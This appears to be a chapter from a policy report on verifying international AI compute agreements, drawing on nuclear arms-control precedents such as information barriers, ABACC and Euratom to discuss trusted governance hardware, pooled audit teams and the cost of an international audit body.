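Nuclear inspectors have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades. To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows only whether the item passed. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser of Princeton University warned that a host who owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

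Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that thirty years of research had produced no information barrier that satisfied both sides. They blamed distrust of the electronics and built a barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in many early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions, and enthusiasts have photographed its circuits and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust it. Such a limited processor leaves little room for hidden software, and a designer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor suited to an inspection device that nobody had yet specified.

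Their prototype is an Apple IIe computer with a standard radiation detector and two added circuit cards, whose plans they published. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 256 channels and merges those into 12 broad bands. For each band, the program squares the difference between the measured count and the count from a trusted reference item, then divides by the reference count. It adds the 12 results, and the item fails if the total is above an agreed threshold. A measurement takes two to three minutes. In 300 trials, the totals clearly separated a cobalt-60 source from the same source with a little caesium-137 added. The program is only about 4,000 bytes long, so a reviewer could read all of it.

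The trials used weak laboratory sources, not warheads. Kütt and Glaser also had not yet shown how inspectors would confirm that the chip in the socket was a genuine 6502, though they suggested X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. Many universities should be able to make this check. The chip measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm, and its features are about 8 micrometres wide. An electron microscope could image one layer in under an hour, using 80 pixels across each feature and spending two microseconds on each pixel.

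A 6502 is far too slow to serve as a guarantee processor. It runs at about a million clock cycles a second, while one 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, or 12,500 bytes per cycle. But it could do some critical jobs in a governance system that don't need speed, such as comparing two final verdicts or counting the approvals for a firmware update. Even a small state could check those parts for itself. The state would need to insist on old chips, because factories still make the 6502, and anyone tampering with a new one would know how it was going to be used.

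### The barrier that Britain and Norway built

In 2007, Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together. No state with nuclear weapons had previously collaborated on this kind of research with a state that, like Norway, had none. Each country then built a prototype to the joint design. As Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) explained to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the device has a radiation detector and an electronic unit with two lights. The unit shows green if enough of the declared material is present and red if not, then deletes everything else it recorded.

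The designers used ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and then check the one removed. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the data processor, which had handled the secret readings.

The two countries tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, using cobalt-60 in a mock bomb. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and British inspectors had to verify that it was dismantling the bomb. Both prototypes worked, but the inspectors did not practise checking whether the host's equipment was genuine, the step that matters most for governance hardware. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a presentation by a scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, lists among its lessons that such checks "may be elaborate".

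*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a later version that tests whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. In 2012 the team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor runs, to find out whether either version was easier to authenticate. After eight years, the two governments still called the barrier a research tool and said that several problems would make it hard to use in real inspections. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Norwegian team later tested the method on spent nuclear fuel.

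The project shows that a state can help design a device without learning the secrets the device protects. Norwegian engineers helped design the barrier without receiving any information about British warheads. A mid-sized state could likewise help design a guarantee processor without access to anyone's AI models. Its engineers would then know the reason for each constant and design choice, which later auditors often struggle to find out. But the state would have to join before the others settle the design, and it would need engineers to send. A small state with three software engineers could contribute at most to the firmware.

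### Letting the inspector choose which unit to open

A host and an inspector both want to be the last to examine a device in private. The host wants to be sure that the inspector has not added a transmitter, and the inspector wants to be sure that the host has not rigged the result. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a procedure that gives both sides most of what they want.

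The parties develop the device together, and the host privately checks several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and pull apart. The parties seal the remaining copies as spares, test the chosen copy together and use it. The inspector never gets private access to the copy in use, and the host cannot know beforehand which copy the inspector will pick for the inspection.

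Suppose the host rigs a fraction f of a large stock and the inspector dismantles k copies. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is rigged and all k dismantled copies are clean, which has a probability of f(1 − f)ᵏ. This probability is highest when f = 1/(k + 1). If the inspector dismantles one copy, the host does best by rigging half the stock, which gives it a 25% chance of success and a 50% chance of exposure. If the inspector dismantles three, the host's best chance of success falls to about 11%, with a 58% chance of exposure. These figures assume that the examiners recognise a rigged copy when they open one.

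Tolk (2007), of Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, points out in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that inspectors cannot take a unit away once it has measured something secret. Tolk also warns that ordinary testing cannot replace taking a unit away for inspection, since it would miss a hidden switch. Inspectors would therefore need to choose which guarantee processors to examine before any are installed, because an AI company would not let a rival state's laboratory open one that had handled its models unless the company was certain that the device had wiped everything.

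Both sides also have to guard the chosen units from the draw until the inspection, including on the way to the laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues conceded that this could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody yet understood well how to do it in practice. The procedure mainly helps states with laboratories. But drawing a unit takes no expertise, so a state without a laboratory could benefit if the agreement let it choose the unit and send it to any laboratory it liked.

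### Devices that the verifier buys and runs

A verifier has less to audit if it supplies the monitoring device itself. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the verifier purchases hardware anonymously so that an adversary cannot alter the units meant for it. Where possible, the verifier should also buy enough of the critical chips for the whole agreement at once, preferably from a single production lot, which makes inspection simpler. Any state with a purchasing office can do this. Buying anonymously protects against tampering with particular units but not against a backdoor in every unit of that model. It also works only for products with many customers, since a factory that makes guarantee processors for a treaty knows who will receive them.

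The prover then has the opposite worry, that a foreign device in its data centre will leak its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway whose output the prover can check. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway, which calculates hashes of the data and sends only those to the verifier. A passive splitter copies this outgoing optical signal to the prover, which recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and can confirm that the gateway sent nothing else.

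The prover has to keep the original data, because the verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data it was computed from. If the prover misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 random records has a 96% chance of exposing this. The gateway also rewrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as arbitrary header numbers and small variations in timing. The two parties jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs for this.

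A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so an inspector can check it with a microscope, without plans from a chip factory. Inspectors would also have fewer devices to check. If each gateway served 2,000 AI chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 50 gateways, compared with up to 100,000 guarantee processors. The team expects a demonstration gateway to cost about a few months' salary for a few engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts.

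A gateway at the edge of a data centre makes it hard to take out the results of a forbidden computation unnoticed, but it does not monitor the work inside or directly prevent the computation. It also cannot detect a second data centre that the prover has hidden, and somebody has to guard the building against unmonitored cables and radio links. A small state is more likely to have competent guards and inspectors than chip examiners, but it can send them only if the host lets them in.

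### Trusting only one's own processors

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) extends this idea to a complete system that rival states could add to existing data centres. The aim is to deploy it within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. The design assumes that each state works with all its domestic companies against the other side, and that a party can trust a processor only if its own country made and assembled it. Cankaya classes all other processors as "always untrusted, even if inspected". The only parts that both sides have to trust are analog ones, such as fibre splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. These should be easy to replace, so that either side can remove one without warning and send it to a laboratory.

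The gateways only collect evidence. The system evaluates it in a sealed area containing at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster has its own hardware, software and supply chain. When the verifier challenges a hash, all the clusters repeat the computation and check it against the rules, and no result leaves the area unless they agree. Harack and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, with narrow-purpose devices in ordinary data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for more complex computations.

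Even a state's own cluster may need a fast AI chip that the state does not trust. Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted device in charge of that chip. The device sends the chip the computation's inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one. Since a rigged chip never receives the claimed answer, it can match a true claim only by running the computation.

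Applied strictly, Cankaya's rule about domestic processors would leave most states with no processor they can trust, because they have no chip factory. Such a state would have to make an exception by accepting an ally's processor, buying one anonymously or using one old and simple enough to examine. The design at least limits the exception to a small device that compares answers. A state outside the rivalry could also ask for a say in who supplies the third cluster.

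The system would also verify the use of finished models before it could verify training. Training sends far more data between chips, so inspectors would need either a larger sealed perimeter or taps on much faster links. In replies to readers, Cankaya suggests starting with the use of finished models and auditing new models after they are trained, until methods for checking training are ready. An agreement that limits the size of training runs would therefore have to wait for those methods.

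### Two processors from rival blocs

Rival blocs that cannot agree on one trustworthy guarantee processor could install two. Aarne and Petrie outline a design in which each bloc designs and makes a processor to the same specification. All traffic passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor cannot produce a false report unless the other produces the same one. Members of each bloc can rely on their own side's processor, and a state outside both blocs needs only to believe that the blocs do not collude.

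Small states gain the most from a second processor. With one processor, the invented small state was 58% confident in the whole chain and put the chance that the processor's design and silicon were both sound at 0.9², or 81%. With two, a false report can get through only if both are unsound. The chance of that is 0.19², or 3.6%, if the blocs act independently. The state's overall confidence rises to 69%, slightly above the mid-sized state's 67% with one processor. A second processor raises the mid-sized state's confidence to 71% and the chip power's from 81% to 86%.

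The calculation assumes the two processors have different flaws. Both will contain any loophole in the shared specification, and if the two teams borrow the same code, both may contain the same bug. A mid-sized state that wants to review everything also has to read two designs instead of one.

Aarne and Petrie suggest, with illustrative numbers, that redundancy might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. For a data centre with $1 billion of AI chips, the difference would be $50 million. Petrie and Aarne's rough guide to an acceptable burden is 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level political support. By that standard, two processors at 10% would need stronger backing than an ordinary regulation. Cankaya wants the retrofitted system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than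 1%.

The lock also lets each bloc shut down the other's AI chips, and everyone else's, by having its processor deliberately give a wrong answer. If a state thinks each bloc has a 10% chance of doing this, its risk of a shutdown is 10% with one processor and 19% with two. Redundancy therefore suits a state that worries most about false reports better than one that worries most about losing its own data centre.

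Accidental faults would trigger the lock too. Suppose the two processors in each pair accidentally give different results once every 100 years on average. A data centre with 100,000 pairs would then have 1,000 lockouts a year, or nearly three a day, and each could interrupt a training run that needs all the chips. The processors could repeat a calculation before locking, which would clear most random errors. But a saboteur could then make a fault appear only occasionally, so that it looked like an accident.

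Cankaya's system withholds a report when its clusters disagree but lets the AI chips keep running, so an honest fault does less damage, though somebody still has to explain it. A verifier that accepts every excuse lets a cheat pass off violations as malfunctions, but if it treats every fault as cheating, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate the rest. Limiting the number of faults also protects the prover, because a rigged device can leak one bit of information each time it fails on purpose.

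One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a cheat could hide among the false alarms, and that no procedure for investigating them could make up for an unreliable detector. This is a serious problem when AI models judge whether someone used a system for a forbidden purpose. It should be less serious when processors compare hashes, because engineers can measure how often honest hardware produces a mismatch.

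Using two processors still requires a trusted casing. A circuit has to compare their outputs, and anyone who can reach that circuit can make it register a match. Aarne and Petrie therefore say that both blocs would have to trust the casing around it. If they cannot both trust one casing, each bloc could build its own, one inside the other, so that an attacker would have to get through both. A second casing would probably make it even harder to cool the AI chip.

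### An enclosure built by the other side

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the casings for the other's AI chips. A chip's owner is the party most likely to open its casing and tamper with it. If bloc A makes the casings for bloc B's chips, A has a strong incentive to make them as hard to open as it can. A might build in a secret way to open them, but using it would require physical access to the chips, and B can keep A's people out of its data centres. A's incentive to make the casings secure therefore removes much of the need to audit them.

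They reject the same arrangement for the guarantee processor. A casing mostly has to resist people who are physically present, but a guarantee processor has to accept messages from outside. It may also control whether the AI chip can run. If the agreement requires chips to have operating licences, a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let A restrict B's chips in ways that B never agreed to. A could exploit the flaw from its own territory, so guards at B's data centres would not help.

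A state outside both blocs can use this rivalry to verify what A or B is doing. It can rely on A's casings to contain B, and on B's to contain A, as long as neither secretly helps the other. For its own AI chips, it has to accept a casing from one of the blocs and make sure that the maker cannot trigger the tamper response remotely. This check takes an electronics engineer and a set of drawings, and is much easier than finding out whether the casing could withstand an attack by a state.

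## Pooling experts and setting up an international audit body

Even if hardware is easier to check, the small state in the earlier example still has nobody who can examine a chip or try to break into a casing. States can share this work in two ways. In a pooled team, governments lend specialists and equipment to joint audits, and each government draws its own conclusion from the results. An international audit body employs its own staff under a treaty and issues findings in its own name. A pool is quicker to set up, and its members keep the experience they gain. An audit body can serve states that have no specialists to lend, and it can have the right to enter factories that would not admit forty governments separately.

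### What a pooled team can combine

With only its own checks, the small state was 58% confident that all seven claims behind a signed report were true. Suppose it joins a pool with several mid-sized states and sends an engineer to each audit. Assume that a joint audit raises its confidence in a claim to 97%, or 93% for silicon, slightly less than a check at home would because the state has to trust its colleagues. If the pool can audit the design, the silicon and the casing, the small state's confidence in the whole report rises to 69%. If the pool also gets the AI chip's interface documents and a seat where the parties create keys, that confidence rises to 81%, the same level the chip power reached alone. Pooling skills therefore accounts for about half of the gain. The other half depends on permissions that no member of the pool can grant, although a joint request from ten governments is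 harder to refuse than a request from one.

The founders of an audit body have to decide which states to admit. Allies can share files easily, but they tend to buy from the same suppliers and may miss the same flaws. Outsiders will also discount their findings. A pool that includes rivals works more slowly because each side vets what the other sees, but if engineers from both sides sign a report that finds no problems, it is hard to dismiss.

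If a pool's only team misses a backdoor, every member misses it. Suppose 16 engineers working together would find a well-hidden flaw 80% of the time, and eight would find it 65% of the time. If two groups of eight don't confer until both have written their reports, and their chances of missing the flaw are independent, at least one group would find it about 88% of the time. The only extra work from splitting the team is some duplicated reading.

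The government hosting a shared laboratory could delay visas, search the premises or eavesdrop. Two laboratories in different countries, each examining chips from the same production run, reduce that risk. If a member country controls exports of chip technology, its engineers may not be allowed to explain to foreign colleagues what they see in a chip's layout, so the founding agreement needs exemptions for these discussions.

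Secrecy rules can be light for the design files, which are already public. The factory's layout and the AI chip's interface documents need to stay in a locked reading room, and nobody should take copies out. Unrepaired flaws are the most sensitive, because a member could exploit one before the others know. A sensible rule would give every member the same notice on the same day, and give the device's maker a fixed time to repair the flaw before it is published.

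Every member should receive material it can recheck itself. For the firmware, this includes the build instructions, the test inputs and any machine-checkable proofs, which even a small state can rerun on its own computers. For the silicon, members should get the raw images if the factory allows copies, and otherwise a list of every apparent difference between the chip and its layout, with the team's explanation. The report should include dissenting opinions, because a government with few experts can learn a lot from where the experts disagreed. The most lasting benefit is probably that an engineer who has spent three months in the laboratory can afterwards tell a careful foreign audit from a careless one.

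Some useful pooling needs nobody's permission. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. One of the most feasible was a shared database of public information. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements about nuclear programmes twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. A pool of experts could keep a similar database on governance hardware, run by three software engineers, that records every firmware version, reported flaw, change of factory and published audit.

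### Two nuclear precedents

Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes for decades, and both developed enrichment technology that they wanted to keep secret. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most of these inspectors work for their own country's nuclear organisations, and ABACC calls on them for missions, so each country keeps its experts and gains people who know the other's facilities. The IAEA also inspects the plants. The two agencies share some equipment, but each reaches its own conclusion.

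ABACC's members also found ways to inspect without seeing everything. When Brazil built an enrichment plant at Resende, it screened its centrifuges from view. After a dispute, the IAEA agreed to verify the uranium entering and leaving without fully seeing the machines. Under a similar agreement, examiners could work inside a chip factory, compare a chip with its layout, and take away only the result.

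ABACC is a limited model for states of unequal capacity because Argentina and Brazil each had plenty of nuclear engineers and could judge the other's work. If one partner had no engineers, its half of the inspections would be a formality.

Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, handles unequal technical capacity better. The European Commission employs the inspectors, who come from many member states and check civil nuclear material throughout the European Union. A country with no nuclear industry can therefore rely on the same inspectors as France to check its neighbours. If a state refuses entry, the Commission can go to the EU's Court of Justice.

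Few rival states would accept a common court, and Euratom's findings have never satisfied everyone outside it. While governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, critics called Euratom's inspections self-inspection. The IAEA now inspects alongside Euratom and uses its work, but draws its own conclusions. If a pool of allied states audited a guarantee processor, states outside the alliance would probably react the same way.

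### Practising before there is an agreement

National AI safety institutes have already tried a modest form of joint audit. Since 2024, institutes from several countries have run the same tests on the same AI models and compared their results. They found that small differences in method, such as the wording of a prompt or the model's setup, can change the scores. It was useful to find this out before any treaty obligations depended on the scores. But these exercises tested the behaviour of models, which anyone with access can query repeatedly, and did not involve taking hardware apart.

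Chip examiners could run the same kind of exercise. Several laboratories would receive chips from one batch, along with a layout file containing planted differences, as in the Bochum trial. Each laboratory would report what it found, and the organisers would publish the detection rates. A government without its own laboratory could then use those rates to decide whose examination to rely on.

Nuclear seismologists worked like this for much longer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI verification to follow this example in short cycles, because it cannot wait that long, and suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. These would measure what a system detects, how quickly it gives a warning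 and what secrets it leaks.

American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss such work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) considers how to turn an agreement's aims into concrete, checkable claims. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and treats these as complementary. It also discusses research and development that both countries could trust. This matters for a device like the flexHEG because each country would initially distrust a verification method developed wholly in the other. The paper describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

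### Designing the hardware together

States could pool their experts before there is any hardware to audit. Aarne and Petrie consider adapting existing open designs, such as OpenTitan, by having an international group review them and demand a reason for each choice. They expect that sufficiently suspicious states might accept only a design made from scratch, which engineers from all sides would develop together, justifying every choice against the alternatives. If someone could not explain why an odd component was better than the obvious one, the others would suspect a hidden purpose and choose something else.

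They think the casing needs this treatment most. Mathematicians can prove properties of existing firmware and circuit designs, so those designs may be good enough once outsiders have checked them. No comparable method exists for a tamper-resistant casing, and hardware security is a less settled science than cryptography. Commercial casings and security chips were also built to resist less dangerous opponents, often in a hurry and for buyers who could not judge their quality.

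The work would be slow but feasible. Suppose a guarantee processor and its firmware involve 2,000 significant choices, and six engineers spend two hours on each. The meetings would take 24,000 engineer-hours, or about 14 person-years. Every later auditor would then have a written record of the reasons for each choice, which even a state that had no engineer in the meetings could read. The public lacked such a record for the NIST curves for 26 years.

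The procedure has two weaknesses. A saboteur who knows more than the others can give a plausible reason for a bad choice, and an honest designer may have a good reason that has to stay secret. Aarne and Petrie mention DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, as a case where outsiders suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. In the 1990s, one of the IBM designers revealed that the team had chosen the suspicious-looking tables to resist an attack unknown to the public, and had kept quiet to avoid giving the attack away. A strict requirement to justify each choice would have ruled out the stronger tables. The participants could reduce this problem by agreeing to prefer simple, well-studied components even when one side promises something better.

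### Who inspected under past treaties

Most arms control treaties have relied on their members to carry out inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes inspections by the parties themselves, by an organisation that the treaty creates, and by an existing organisation to which the treaty delegates the task. Institutional inspectors appear in 47.4% of the multilateral mechanisms (18 of 38) but only 4.9% of the bilateral ones (3 of 61). The counts are inferred from the percentages and are the only ones that add up to 99.

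Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The reason is largely practical, since two states can inspect each other, but 40 states all inspecting one another would have 1,560 inspecting relationships to manage. They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

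The evidence for this is weaker than the tenfold difference suggests. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. One treaty can also contain several mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms are not independent cases. The percentages also measure how often negotiators chose institutional inspectors, not how well those inspectors performed.

A companion analysis, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, suggests that bringing in many states may mean weaker verification. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no inspectorate, scored 19. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and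 several powers is the exception among the high scorers, at 49. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the gap between the top and bottom scores is too wide to depend on them.

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had equal reason to demand strict inspections and equal ability to carry them out. States negotiating over governance hardware would often lack that symmetry. Those without chip engineers could easily settle for weak inspection rights because they don't know what to ask for, or because the chip powers can refuse stronger ones without much consequence. Experts from a pool could help even before any audit by advising these states in the negotiations.

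Bilateral treaties also contain protections that a multilateral audit agreement could borrow. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that forbid interfering with another state's own surveillance, such as by satellite, and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. For governance hardware, an equivalent clause would forbid members from using patents, licences or export controls to stop another member from dissecting a device it has bought. This would protect every independent audit, including those by states that never joined a pool.

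### Choices in building an audit body

The mandate could be narrow or very wide. A narrow body would certify that particular designs, firmware versions and production batches meet the agreed standard. Aarne and Petrie's international body would also create the standard, keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and decide which chips need governance hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a technical body that would coordinate a ban on training runs above about 10²⁴ operations and the monitoring of those above 10²². Its inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips.

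A wide mandate means that one organisation audits its own design. It also makes agreement harder, because a state may want reliable audits but oppose limits on training. Separating the audit body from the designers and from whoever enforces the rules would avoid both problems, but it would require another organisation.

The body should refuse to certify a device unless it can see the factory's layout, draw its own samples, read the interface documents and attend key ceremonies. Companies hold most of what the auditors need, so each member state must pass laws requiring its companies to cooperate. Krawec suggests a confidential hardware inventory for each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states submit to the IAEA, but thinks it unlikely in the near term because no central authority has the power to demand it.

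Some inspections should start without anyone asking for them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers because states have been unwilling to request challenge inspections when a suspected violator had a great power as its patron. A small state that depends on a chip power for its hardware would be especially reluctant. For governance hardware, the triggers might include two devices with the same key, a firmware hash that matches no approved version, or a sampled chip that differs from its layout. Any of these would open an investigation without a vote or an accusation.

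The founders also have to set the number of chips the body will image, because that number determines which attackers it can catch. If they leave it to annual negotiation, the largest contributors can quietly shrink the sample. Such numbers have often been political. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert, and that each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could tolerate.

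Publication is easier to arrange because much of the design is already public. The body could publish the hashes of approved firmware, the number of chips it examined, its detection rate in blind trials and a graded verdict like Britain's "limited assurance" for Huawei. Members would read the full technical report in a secure room. Daley similarly proposes a panel that both sides trust, which would protect its methods but release its conclusions and their ranges of uncertainty. Outsiders need the detection rate most, because a finding of no problems is weak evidence if the laboratory detects only half of those present.

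The head of the audit team should sign technical findings without a vote by members, though any member could attach a dissent. Members would still have to vote on other matters, such as the budget or a change to the rules in the firmware. Suppose the body has 40 members, with 12 in each of two rival blocs and 16 in neither. A two-thirds majority needs 27 votes, so one bloc and the 16 others could impose a new rule on the other bloc, which would probably leave. If both blocs have to agree, either can veto an update, and chips that need a new update every three months might stop working. Aarne and Petrie would keep the existing rules in force longer when members disagree, with a baseline set of rules as the fallback.

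Scher and colleagues avoid large votes by giving the decisions to an executive council that initially has only two members, the United States and China, but could admit others later. They argue that the agreement can adapt faster if few parties have to consent to changes, and that this arrangement reflects where the power lies. For other states, access to evidence would matter more than a vote, because they could at least insist on seeing the images and test results behind decisions they cannot influence.

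### Spreading laboratory work and sharing data

The OPCW and the CTBTO, the nuclear test ban organisation, have dealt with unequal capacity in nearly opposite ways. The OPCW sends chemical samples to designated laboratories in member states, which must keep passing proficiency tests to remain designated. It divides each sample its inspectors collect, codes the parts and sends them with control samples to laboratories in different countries, so that no government can rig the result by controlling one laboratory. But the designated laboratories are mostly in Europe, Asia and North America, with very few in Africa and Latin America, so many members still rely entirely on other countries' chemists.

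The CTBTO shares data instead of samples. Its monitoring network, which has 337 facilities according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, uses seismic and other sensors to detect nuclear explosions. A data centre in Vienna analyses the signals and gives members both the raw data and its own bulletins. The members, rather than the centre, decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Many of them could not interpret the data unaided, so the CTBTO trains their analysts and provides some national data centres with equipment and software. The network operates even though the treaty has never entered into force.

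An audit body for governance hardware could use both methods. Chips, like chemical samples, have to be examined in expensive laboratories that only a few places have. Firmware, proofs, attestation logs and microscope images can be sent to every member at once, as seismic data are. A small state could not take the microscope images itself, but its trained analysts could use good software to check the places where a chip seems to differ from its layout, such as the 360 false alarms on Bochum's 28 nm chip.

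Such training also gives weaker states a reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the OPCW supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry and that the IAEA does the same for nuclear energy. It suggests that AI agreements could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI. Courses in firmware review might be less attractive than those applications, but they would train people who can check the body's own work.

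### A rough budget

The cost of such a body depends mainly on what it examines. Suppose there is one guarantee processor design, a 2 mm² chip made at 28 nm, with one type of casing and quarterly firmware updates. Its makers fit it to three new AI chips a year. All the figures below are assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and proofs | One permanent team | 4 |
| Design and firmware | Two separate teams of eight, both reviewing all four updates | 16 |
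| Silicon | 60 chips a year, at four laboratories with ten people each | 40 |
| Connection to the AI chip | Two engineers for each new AI chip | 6 |
| Keys and updates | Attendance whenever parties create keys or approve updates | 4 |
| Casing | One permanent team of attackers | 8 |
| Factory and test centres | Four posts filled at all hours, with five people for each | 20 |
| Data-centre visits | 100 a year, each taking three people two weeks | 14 |
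| Management, law, security and training | | 30 |
| Total | | 142 |

At the earlier estimate of 750 hours per chip, imaging 60 chips takes 45,000 hours. If a microscope runs for 6,000 hours a year, partly unattended, the body needs eight microscopes, two in each laboratory. The staffing is lean in places, with 20 people budgeted for four posts, while the United States kept about 30 inspectors beside a single Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years.

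If each employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, staff would cost $35.5 million a year. Equipping a laboratory might cost $15 million, so equipping four would cost $12 million a year when spread over five years. Running them would cost another $8 million a year. Travel and the finished devices that the casing team destroys would add $3 million, and computing and a secure network would add $5 million. The total is about $64 million a year. That is about 0.06% of $100 billion in global spending on AI chips, far below the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne consider an acceptable burden for the hardware itself in ordinary circumstances.

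The silicon work accounts for about $30 million, or half a million dollars for each chip examined. Sixty chips are more than enough to find a detectable Trojan that is in every chip. If only 1% of the chips contain it and examiners recognise it half the time, the chance of catching it in a year falls to 26%. Examining the 598 chips needed for a 95% chance would cost about $300 million and require about 400 laboratory staff. The members would have to decide whether to spend that much on examining chips or to put the money into guarding the layout and the masks.

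The choice of manufacturing process matters even more. Imaging just the four finest layers of a chip made on a leading-edge process would take about 4,400 hours, so imaging 60 chips would occupy 44 microscopes. If states want an affordable audit body, they need to agree on an older process for the guarantee processor before they set up the body.

### Staff, secrets and pace

An audit body could end up staffed by people from the states it is supposed to watch. Most people with experience of modern chips have worked for a few companies in a few countries, and hiring purely on merit would reproduce that pattern. If 70% of qualified silicon analysts come from one bloc, a randomly chosen team of four has a 24% chance of coming entirely from that bloc. Rules can prevent this by requiring mixed teams, barring people from leading the audit of a former employer's product, and reserving junior posts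 for people from states with little capacity. Quotas may lower the average skill at first, especially for work on silicon and casings, since far more countries have people who can review firmware.

Pay may be a harder problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and those of senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Even the lowest engineering salary in that range is almost four times the highest inspector salary. They also say that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives away experienced people.

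The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty for a hardware audit body, which would mostly hire firmware engineers, microscopists and specialists in physical attacks, few of whom earn as much as a leading AI researcher. The body could also pay its scarcest people properly. If 40 of its staff cost $600,000 each instead of $250,000, the budget would rise by $14 million, or 22%. Governments that pay their own officials much less would resent this, but without such salaries the laboratory would miss things. Another option is to borrow experts from their ordinary employers, as ABACC does with its inspectors, although a borrowed expert may feel more loyalty to the employer than to the body.

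Any arrangement that lets foreigners see how something works risks leaks. If each member independently has a 2% chance a year of leaking a layout, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with ten members and 55% with forty. Publishing the guarantee processor's design removes much of what could be stolen. The factory's cells and the AI chip's interface remain secret, but examiners can study both on the owner's premises without taking copies. Daley calls for "filterability", which means that the inspected party can verify what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed, and does not have to rely on the inspectors' promises.

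Daley is not confident that this will work against a state. Better analysis lets a monitor detect more cheating, but it also lets the monitor infer more secrets from harmless-looking data, including data collected years earlier. The inspected state then restricts access, uncertainty grows, and opponents of the agreement demand more intrusive checks. Hardware audits should be less prone to this spiral than continuous monitoring of AI training, because a chip taken from the factory has never handled anybody's models. Visits to data centres are more prone to it. Members would also worry that inspectors might share what they learn with their home countries' intelligence services.

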